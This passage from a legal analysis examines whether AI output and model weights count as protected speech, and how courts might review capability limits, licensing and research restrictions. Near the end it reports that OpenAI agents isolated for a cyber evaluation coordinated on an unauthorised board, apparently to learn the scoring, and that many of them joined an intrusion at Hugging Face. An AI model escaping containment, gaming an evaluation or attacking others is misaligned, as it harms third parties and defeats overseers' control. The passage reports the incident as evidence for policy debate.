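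*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gave developers a stronger precedent. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, because legislators believed the platforms were suppressing conservative views. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained, as guidance, that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to display and how to order them, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI developers, who also select and arrange large amounts of other people's speech.

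The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, without regard to the platform's own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, doubted that people would still be making the expressive choice if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool decide which posts those were. A chatbot's developer is in a similar position, because it sets general policies and the model produces the words.

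A federal appeals court soon took a broader view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her, and the court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this could be right, since a designer who promotes posts that appeal to both sides of a dispute is acting on an idea about public life. But the ruling exposed TikTok to liability, because American law shields platforms only from liability for other people's content. A developer that claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression may likewise find it harder to avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

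Salib denies that a model's answers are the developer's expression. The designer of a video game uses software to tell a particular story, whereas a general-purpose model is valuable because it can write about almost anything, including subjects its makers know nothing about and opinions they reject. He compares a model's answers to the words of a child, which are not the parents' expression. He gives the example of asking a model for its favourite number, where nearly all of the infinitely many possible answers differ from the one its programmers would give. Developers' terms of use support him. OpenAI, for example, warns its customers that output may be offensive and does not represent the company's views.

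Whether an AI output is the developer's expression probably depends on the output. Atkinson and colleagues accept that protection is more likely the more closely a developer directs a model towards a particular output, but say an insignificant filter is not enough. A chatbot that a political party trains to defend its programme is much like a pamphlet. A general assistant's refusal to write racist jokes is also arguably expressive, because the company chose that policy and would defend it. But if someone tricks the assistant into giving instructions for growing a pathogen, the instructions express nothing the company wanted to say. On this reasoning, a developer could object more convincingly to a law that forced it to drop its refusals than to one that required it to refuse requests for help with weapons.

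### The user

People have long used machines to express themselves, and few would deny a photographer free speech rights because the camera makes the picture. In a 2023 essay, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that if the government forbids someone to create or use a text made with AI, it is regulating a person, even though software generated the text.

Salib answers that users prompt a model because they want something they have not thought of themselves. If a person asks a friend a question, the friend's reply is not the asker's speech, and Salib sees no reason to treat a chatbot's reply differently. The United States Copyright Office took a similar view of authorship in January 2025, when it concluded that prompts alone, given how the technology then worked, do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

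Free speech does not depend on authorship. A protester who recites someone else's poem at a rally is speaking, and so is a user who publishes a chatbot's text because they agree with it. Brown therefore distinguishes a private exchange with a chatbot from the publication of its output elsewhere. Even Salib's approach substantially protects a user who publishes the output, because publishing is human speech. State laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) often restrict this kind of publication, so they can face free speech challenges however courts classify the output itself.

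The status of private exchanges between users and AI models remains contested. For Salib, models may be tools for speech when people use them to edit, proofread or brainstorm. American courts protect tools for speech, such as loudspeakers and theatres, but less strongly than speech itself.

### The recipient

Many who argue that freedom of speech covers AI output rely mainly on the rights of its readers. Their leading precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law made the Post Office hold back foreign mail that officials classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's freedom of speech, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights.

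Volokh, Lemley and Henderson apply this reasoning to AI in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that readers can learn from a text whether or not its source has rights, so the government must justify keeping it from them, and that users also need AI output as material for their own writing. They believe that AI output will often be its creators' speech too, but their argument about readers does not depend on that. TechFreedom, an American think tank that argues against most regulation of AI output, goes much further. Its lawyer Corbin Barthold argues in a paper that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, are content-based restrictions that would fail strict scrutiny.

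Atkinson and colleagues reply that a right to hear speech presupposes speech, and that a model that intends nothing does not speak. The foreign pamphlets in *Lamont*, by contrast, had human authors. People also learn from barometers and X-ray machines, and nobody calls a law on the accuracy of X-ray machines censorship. But a chatbot's answer, unlike an X-ray image, can contain an argument about abortion or tax policy, which a reader accepts or rejects much as they would an argument in a book. Its usefulness for forming an opinion does not depend on anyone having meant it.

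Salib takes a position between the two. He proposes treating AI output as the speech of a speaker without rights, like a foreigner abroad, whose listeners still have a constitutional interest in hearing it. Courts can give that interest little protection. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused entry to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics' rights were at stake but required only a facially legitimate and genuine reason for the refusal. Courts defer unusually strongly to the government on immigration, so readers of AI output would probably get more protection than the academics did. Salib expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard, which would leave legislators considerable freedom to write safety rules.

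### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An American court considered some of these arguments in a case about Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida. He killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing among other things that the product was defectively designed. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output.

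In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that at that stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and other protected media, but she found that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression. She also cited Barrett's doubts in *Moody*.

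The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so the ruling is not a finding that AI output is unprotected. She could have returned to the question with more evidence, but never did because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other judges may follow her reasoning but do not have to. The ruling does show that a court can reject the assumption that anything made of words is speech. It also let the company rely on its users' rights against the family of a user who had died, an awkward result that the recipient argument will produce again.

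### Europe and international law

European scholars have written much less about whether machines produce protected speech. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, argues that output can be protected even if nobody speaks, and contrasts this with copyright, which requires a human author. He thinks none of the usual reasons for protecting speech (self-fulfilment, democracy and the search for truth) necessarily excludes machines, though he admits they may have limited force there. He puts more weight on distrust of state control. If a government decides what chatbots may tell citizens about politics, it gains power over public debate whether or not a chatbot has anything to express.

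China shows why distrust of the state is a reason to protect AI output. Its rules require AI systems to adhere to "socialist core values", and Paradis describes how developers there remove unwanted training data and keep lists of sensitive words, which include "Winnie the Pooh". Distrust is a weaker reason to protect instructions for making nerve gas, because nobody suspects the state of restricting them to suppress an opinion. Bassini also leaves the user's role aside because individual users have less ability to shape the public sphere. This is a gap, since much AI output reaches the public only because users publish it.

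The European Convention offers some support for Bassini, because Article 10 expressly includes the freedom to receive information and ideas. In *Autronic v Switzerland* (1990), an electronics company wanted to demonstrate a satellite dish at a trade fair by showing Soviet television. The Swiss authorities refused because the Soviet Union had not consented. The government argued that the company cared about selling dishes, not about the programmes, but the Strasbourg court held that Article 10 also protects the means of receiving information, and found a breach. An AI company could use the same reasoning to answer the objection that it is selling a product rather than expressing a view.

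The case does not remove the need for a speaker, because Soviet broadcasters had made the programmes. In *Leander v Sweden* (1987), the same court said that the right to receive information bars governments from preventing people from receiving what others are willing to impart. A developer who offers a chatbot is, in one sense, willing to impart its answers, although it does not know what they will be. The main question for a European court would be whether that is enough.

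National courts have faced a similar question with search engines. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a complaint from a businessman whose name Google's autocomplete feature linked with "Scientology" and "fraud". The court weighed his personality rights against Google's interests in freedom of expression and economic activity, even though nobody at Google had written the suggestions. It held that Google had to act once it knew of an unlawful suggestion.

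The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes criteria for deciding when AI-assisted expression might be protected as human expression. An intergovernmental committee on media wrote it, and it does not bind the Strasbourg court. The committee's approach still depends on a human being, so it is closer to the user's claim than to Bassini's idea of speech without a speaker. The committee warned that badly designed filters could amount to censorship, but also that biased training data, the dominance of English and models' tendency to flatter their users can impair the right to receive reliable and varied information. The recipient's right can therefore be used to support regulation as well as oppose it, especially in Europe, where states have positive obligations to protect expression.

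Article 19(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty in force since 1976, protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds through any media of their choice. States may restrict this freedom only by law and where necessary for listed aims. The freedom to seek information fits the case of a person questioning a chatbot fairly well. Article 19(1) protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and states may not restrict it. Evelyn Aswad, an international lawyer, argued in *Losing the Freedom to Be Human* (2020) that this right has consequences for technology that infers or manipulates people's opinions. Her argument would strengthen a user's complaint about a manipulative chatbot, but it would not give the developer a right to operate one.

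### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Whatever courts decide about output, a developer has ordinary free speech rights in what its own staff say in public. The leading AI case on this point arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the department but did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused and publicly criticised the demand.

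In social media posts on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. In March the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation and the two directives in California, and the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

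Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in California on 26 March. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* (2026) explains that the government had known of and accepted the same limits on Claude since March 2025, and that the department had since praised the company and given it security clearance. The change was that Anthropic had criticised the department in public, and an internal memorandum complained of its increasingly hostile manner in the press. On 27 August Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) lists three independent grounds: the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company notice and a hearing, and exceeded its powers under the statute. The department remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

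On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The department had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public statements about AI safety, and the majority concluded that the department acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term. The two courts thus differed on why the department acted in the same dispute, and a retaliation claim depends on that reason. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected to the majority's broad reading of the statute.

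On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

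Neither ruling settled whether Claude's answers are speech. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the procurement statute is still relevant, because the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and a judge who follows *Moody* might see the same training as an editorial choice. The government was acting as a customer here, so it did not claim to regulate what Claude could say to the public. A law requiring developers to remove such refusals for every customer would raise a question about compelled expression that neither court had to answer.

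### Source code and model weights

Source code is the form of a program that people write and can read. In the 1990s, American courts first had to decide whether it is protected expression. The government then treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting it online could count as export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rule was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected,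 but applied intermediate scrutiny because code also makes computers do things.

That second point has decided most later cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did and not what it conveyed. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), a challenge to the same copyright law. Developers who rely on these cases can therefore expect to establish that the First Amendment covers their code more often than they defeat the restriction.

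Some authors doubt that the cases help with model weights at all. Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, whose argument Paradis quotes, point out that an automated process produces weights during training, so no human writes them, and that humans cannot read them in any ordinary sense. Leading specialists needed months and large amounts of computing power to begin explaining how one medium-sized model works. Rozenshtein had earlier argued that algorithms at least express ideas, while weights are unintelligible until somebody runs them. Atkinson and colleagues say in a footnote that models are not code and are not made of code. These authors can thus accept *Junger* without extending it to weights, since the court protected source code as a means for people to exchange ideas about programming.

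Paradis reverses this ranking. He treats algorithms as instructions, which courts have usually allowed governments to restrict under the *O'Brien* test. He treats language model weights as data that represent a large body of human speech. The developer chooses which texts go into training and how much they count, much as an editor compiles an anthology, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts will answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, since a digital photograph is also meaningless until a computer decodes it. He concludes that laws on the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny. He limits the claim to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding has whatever protection scientific data have.

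The comparison with a photograph is weaker than it looks because decoding a photograph recovers the picture that somebody took, whereas running a model produces new text, apart from passages it has memorised. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds no existing legal rule that makes it decisive. His argument from editing works better against a law dictating the political balance of training data, which would interfere directly with the developer's selection, than against a ban on publishing weights that a published test shows can assist with weapons. Such a ban would stop the developer from distributing the finished collection but would not interfere directly with the selection.

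Opponents of coverage also rely on the fact that people largely cannot read weights, which may change as researchers learn to interpret them. If researchers start exchanging findings by publishing and examining weights, weights will look more like Bernstein's program. A university group that releases a model together with a paper already has a better claim than a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access. In the EU, such a group could also rely on the freedom of research in Article 13 of the Charter, so its claim would not depend entirely on whether weights can be speech.

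### What coverage would change for each kind of limit

The answer matters most for restrictions on output. If American courts treat output as fully protected speech, they will apply strict scrutiny to a rule against particular content unless the content falls into an established exception, such as defamation or incitement. If readers have only the weaker interest Salib describes, courts will apply intermediate scrutiny or less. If the First Amendment does not cover output at all, the rule needs only a rational purpose. That would allow a ban on weapons instructions, but it might also let a state forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. Courts could avoid that result by protecting readers against political censorship while still allowing rules on dangerous instructions.

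For capability limits, whether weights count as speech matters more than whether output does, because a licensing rule is a prior restraint only if publishing weights is speech. Courts could protect output but not weights, in which case a limit on weights would restrict expression only indirectly and *O'Brien* would be the natural test.

Compute thresholds and caps are the rules furthest removed from content. In Paradis's view, even a rule triggered by a model's size needs strict scrutiny, because it burdens the making of an expressive work. In the opposing view, computing power is an industrial input, so these rules need only a rational basis. A court might take a middle position and treat computing power as a tool for speech. It would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which would allow a modest threshold more easily than a low cap.

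The choice is less stark in Europe, because a developer whose work was not covered by freedom of expression would still have the freedom to conduct a business. Coverage would make review stricter, but the state could usually show one of the aims on the closed list in Article 10(2) of the Convention, since nearly all AI safety laws pursue public safety, the prevention of crime or the protection of health.

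## Limits on what a model may be able to do

Whether a capability limit restricts speech depends partly on its design. A legislature can ban the release of models with a specified dangerous ability, license releases case by case, or restrict research, for example by making certain findings secret. No court has ruled on any of these designs for AI. In the United States, the legal debate has centred on a California bill that nearly became law.

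### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it commercially, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision; and other harms of comparable gravity. Developers could still train and test such models if they first put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down. They judged the risk themselves and did not need official approval for a release, but they had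 to send the state's attorney general a signed statement within 30 days of release and could be sued if they had not taken reasonable care.

Critics said that the bill violated the First Amendment by restricting the publication of model weights and penalising models for what they might output. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about an earlier draft, uses the reasoning of *Corley* to argue that the bill targeted what weights do, not what they express. The article compares the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. It accepts that California could not deliberately set impossible standards or reject safety certifications without reading them.

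The distinction between function and content gives the California bill only limited protection. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a law can be content-based if it defines the speech it restricts by function or purpose. The Court also took TikTok's inability to avoid the law by changing its speech as a sign that the law was content-neutral. The California bill lacks that sign of neutrality, because a developer could avoid its restriction by retraining the model until it no longer gave the dangerous instructions.

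The bill's definition of critical harm covered crimes committed by a model, which are conduct. But its part on cyberattacks included "precise instructions" for carrying them out, and the bill exempted harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A judge would have to look at what the model wrote to apply that exemption, which makes the rule look content-based. The exemption also spares a great deal of harmless speech, however, which would help the state show narrow tailoring.

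The free speech question matters only if weights and output are protected speech, and even then the state could win under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an organisation wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups how to use international law and resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld the federal ban on such support, although it restricted speech, because any help could free up a group's resources for violence. Mark and Scher compare this with publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which would spare an attacker much of the work. They also note that the government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States.

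SB 1047 never reached a court because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom (2024) objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a rule based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, while applying strict standards to even the basic functions of large ones. He also wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. These were policy objections, but a developer could turn them into legal arguments. The complaint about smaller models would be weak, since the Supreme Court said in the TikTok case that the First Amendment lets a legislature tackle a problem in stages. The complaint about basic functions is stronger against the bill's paperwork requirements than against its release ban, which applied only where the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, however, waiting for stronger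 evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump.

### Predictions about security

Legislators who restrict a capability usually want to act before anyone has used it to cause a disaster, so a court has to judge a forecast. TikTok's lawyers disputed such a forecast, arguing that China was unlikely to make the company hand over its users' data because China had better ways to spy on Americans. The Supreme Court did not ask for proof that China had ever made TikTok hand over data. It said that it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" and that the government's forecast was at least a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including a record of Chinese efforts to collect data on Americans.

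The company also proposed milder measures, including disclosure duties, limits on data sharing and a negotiated security agreement. The Court followed *Ward* and did not require the least restrictive measure. It stressed that the ban was conditional, since the app could stay if its Chinese owner sold it. A ban on a dangerous capability is similarly conditional, because the developer may release the model once it has removed the capability. But this option is of little use if nobody knows how to remove the capability without ruining the model.

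Developers can distinguish the case because the law concerned a foreign adversary's control of an app, and the Court said that a law targeting any other speaker would need separate consideration. The Court also relied only on the public record and set aside the government's classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns because the other side cannot answer it. This could make it harder for a government to defend an AI rule, since publishing a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen might itself be dangerous. Gorsuch also doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he thought that it served a compelling interest and that the alternatives had proved inadequate after years of failed negotiations. A legislature that wants the same deference would do well to build a public record and try milder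 measures first, or at least explain why they would fail.

### A licence before release

A licensing requirement changes the American analysis because the state stops a release before any court has found it harmful. The model for testing such schemes is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may require exhibitors to submit films for approval only if the procedure has certain safeguards. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed period, it must grant a licence or go to court to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo,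 and a final judicial decision must follow promptly.

Maryland offered none of this. An exhibitor had to bring the appeal himself and persuade the judges. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six. The state's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, which suggests that a censor can block many lawful films when few exhibitors appeal. Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, would have abolished film censorship altogether.

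Applying *Freedman* to AI would upset the usual design of a licensing scheme. In the approval scheme that Mark and Scher examine, the developer must show that its model is safe, but they also list the government's burden of justifying a refusal among the safeguards a scheme needs. A statute could try to meet both requirements by having the developer submit a full set of test results, then giving the regulator perhaps sixty days to approve the model or go to court and prove that the model meets the statutory definition of danger. Drug approval takes far longer. The Court said that time limits may follow an industry's habits, and that a state could ask for early submission of films because they are scheduled well in advance. AI developers also plan releases ahead, though competition sometimes makes them hurry.

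Under *Freedman*, a developer could challenge an overly broad licensing law without having applied for a licence, so the scheme might face a lawsuit before the regulator had refused anyone. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks, the Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme needs clear standards but not *Freedman*'s safeguards. Whether capability tests are content-neutral could therefore decide who has to go to court and how fast.

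Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme would probably survive as an administrative prior restraint, their term for a permit system that does not ban expression outright. They warn that a moratorium would come much closer to a classic prior restraint, an order forbidding publication. They also expect that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because courts do not readily read such a broad power into an old one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents this work as a starting point, since the topic lay outside the expertise of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team that supervised it.

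### Restrictions on research in the United States

The law limits the government more strictly when it tries to suppress dangerous knowledge, because publishing research is speech even if model weights are not. To forbid a publication, the government must show that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". This test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War.

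The government met that test in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and the editors said that the information was already public and would show readers that official secrecy was an illusion. The physicist Hans Bethe told the court that the article contained unpublished design concepts. Judge Robert Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches to building the weapon, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide and observed that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". Only five countries then had the weapon, and he thought that even delaying others mattered.

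Warren relied on what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly prohibits people from disclosing data on nuclear weapons if they have reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States. No such statute had supported the government in the Pentagon Papers case.

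According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the injunction ended when the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret information. The magazine ran the article in November 1979. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, and other judges need not follow it.

The reasoning would partly suit a ban on AI research. A discovery that makes training much cheaper could help a hostile group, as Warren feared Morland's article would help a country. But the argument from disparity of risk is dangerously general, because it would justify silencing almost anyone if the imagined disaster were large enough. Warren was also dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought that a court would demand hard evidence and that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction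 by AI. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

Banning an experiment is different from banning publication of its results. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to experiment, and the government already controls work with dangerous pathogens. A law that forbade certain training runs would therefore look more like a laboratory safety rule than a ban on publication, unless a court accepted that training a model is itself expression.

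### Product bans and precaution in Europe

Under the precautionary principle, European judges have long let legislatures take protective measures before science has fully established a risk. The main judgment on the principle's limits is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The Council of the EU had withdrawn permission to add the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. It feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Pfizer, the only producer, pointed out that the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk.

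The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. A legislature may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture, but it need not wait for conclusive proof. It must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and it may depart from its experts' opinion if it gives reasons of comparable scientific weight. A legislature regulating AI would meet this standard more easily with test results, incident reports and independent evaluations than with arguments about what a future system might do.

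*Swedish Match* (2018) shows how far a legislature may go in banning a product. The EU prohibits snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, everywhere except Sweden. A Swedish manufacturer and a British group that promotes less harmful nicotine products argued that snus was much safer than cigarettes and could help smokers quit. The Court of Justice upheld the ban because scientists disagreed about these benefits, snus was addictive and harmful, and selling it in new markets could attract young people. As in *Fedesa*, the Court asked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate. It found any limit on Charter rights justified under Article 52(1).

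A developer of a model that can attack computer networks could argue that the model also helps defenders and, much as the snus manufacturer did in *Swedish Match*, that safer versions of a dangerous thing should be welcome. Following that judgment, a court would probably let the legislature decide that the risk was not worth taking. It might accept a ban more readily if the capability were not yet widely on sale, since the novelty of snus outside Sweden counted in favour of prohibition. But if the court applied the stricter review of *Digital Rights Ireland* because a model, unlike snus, conveys information, the legislature would have to explain why it had not simply restricted the harmful uses.

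### Nuclear licences and the remaining risk

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered licensing under uncertainty in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision. A neighbour had challenged a permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions required by the state of science and technology. An administrative court doubted that parliament could leave so much to that phrase.

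The Constitutional Court upheld the law. It reasoned that a fixed list of technical requirements would soon be out of date, whereas a reference to current science would keep raising the standard of protection. It also refused to require the state to exclude every possible danger, because that would effectively ban almost any technology that needs a permit. The court held that citizens must live with the risk that remains once practical reason has ruled out harm, and that in such uncertainty the choice belongs to the legislature and the government.

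The court also accepted that the authorities could refuse a licence to an applicant who met every condition, because nuclear power carried exceptional hazards. In *AGET Iraklis*, by contrast, the Court of Justice ruled against a ministerial veto over redundancies because its criteria were vague. An EU legislature that wanted a flexible licence for AI could argue that catastrophic risk justifies the German approach. But that approach does not bind the Court of Justice, and a developer could reply that nuclear regulators were able to rely on decades of physics. A statute that named the dangerous capabilities and let the regulator update the tests would have some of the precision required in *AGET Iraklis* and some of the flexibility the German court allowed.

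### Freedom of science in Europe

Article 13 of the Charter would support researchers who challenged a limit on their work, though the Court of Justice has seldom ruled on it. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court found that Hungary had breached the article by requiring foreign universities to operate in their home country and to be covered by an international agreement. The law was widely seen as aimed at the Central European University in Budapest. The Court read academic freedom broadly, to include conducting research and spreading its results. The EU legislature has also been cautious about restricting research. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to testing before a product reaches the market.

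A company could claim protection for its researchers under Article 13, whose first sentence mentions scientific research without limiting it to universities. But the claim might be weaker for a team that is building a product and shares nothing than for one that publishes its methods.

The closest precedent for restricting research under uncertainty is a 2010 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld a genetic engineering law that the state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged. The law required a public register of fields with genetically modified plants, imposed duties of care, and made growers liable if their crops spread to neighbouring farms, even if the growers were not at fault. Some of these rules applied to scientists' field trials. The German constitution does not expressly provide for limits on freedom of science, so only other interests that it protects can justify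 a restriction. The court relied on human life and health, property, and the state's responsibility to future generations for the natural foundations of life. It stressed that genetic engineering intervenes in the basic structures of living things, that its effects may be hard or impossible to reverse, and that scientists had not settled what its long-term consequences were. The legislature could therefore regulate a basic risk without proof of a specific danger.

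The argument from irreversibility applies well to published model weights, because nobody can recall them, but much less well to a model that stays on a company's servers. The German law offers only modest support for a research ban, because it regulated how scientists conducted field trials and what they paid if something went wrong, but did not forbid them to investigate a question.

### The evidence a court would see

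The same test of necessity can lead to different results for different capabilities, because the evidence is uneven. A developer contesting a limit on biological capabilities would cite a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference of about one person.

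The result is evidence against a broad claim that chatbots turn amateurs into weapon makers, but it does not show that they never will. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models were about a year older than those on sale in the summer of 2026. The trial also did not measure what a model adds to the work of trained scientists. In Europe, a legislature that ignored the trial would be vulnerable under *Pfizer*, but one that discussed it and explained its limits would probably keep its discretion. An American court applying the deference of the TikTok case might accept the same explanation. The state would find the limit harder to defend under strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling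 violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed at best a correlation and the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

The government has stronger evidence on cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a finding, though it might gain from looking powerful. A court would still want independent confirmation.

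The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that the danger is not just hypothetical, because it happened outside a test environment. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The intrusion does not prove a risk of mass casualties, and a developer would say that it shows one company's poor containment, not a danger in every model with similar skills.

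### Milder measures

Someone challenging a ban on a capability would argue that the state could control access to it instead. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this argument, since the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. If that works, a ban unnecessarily restricts many harmless uses. The argument fails, as it does for filters, once a model's weights are public. A legislature could therefore ban publishing the weights of models above a set level of danger, while allowing supervised access on the developer's servers. This would be much easier to defend as necessary than a complete ban.

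Monitoring has a similar limit. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Monitoring can stop a second attack, but a court could reasonably find it inadequate where the first might kill thousands. Tighter monitoring also means reading more of what users write, so it shifts part of the burden from the developer to users.

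Liability applies after harm has occurred, and it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. The California Legislature's bill combined liability with the release ban. Its civil penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for a model near the bill's threshold, plus damages. That penalty is small compared with the $500 million of damage that the bill treated as a critical harm. A challenger could also ask why developers' voluntary safety commitments are not enough. After the veto, Senator Wiener said in a statement from his office that such commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

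These comparisons matter more under stricter review. Under *Fedesa* or intermediate scrutiny, a legislature could probably choose a ban anyway. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to prove that access controls and monitoring would not protect the public adequately, which would probably be easier to prove for open weights than for a hosted service.

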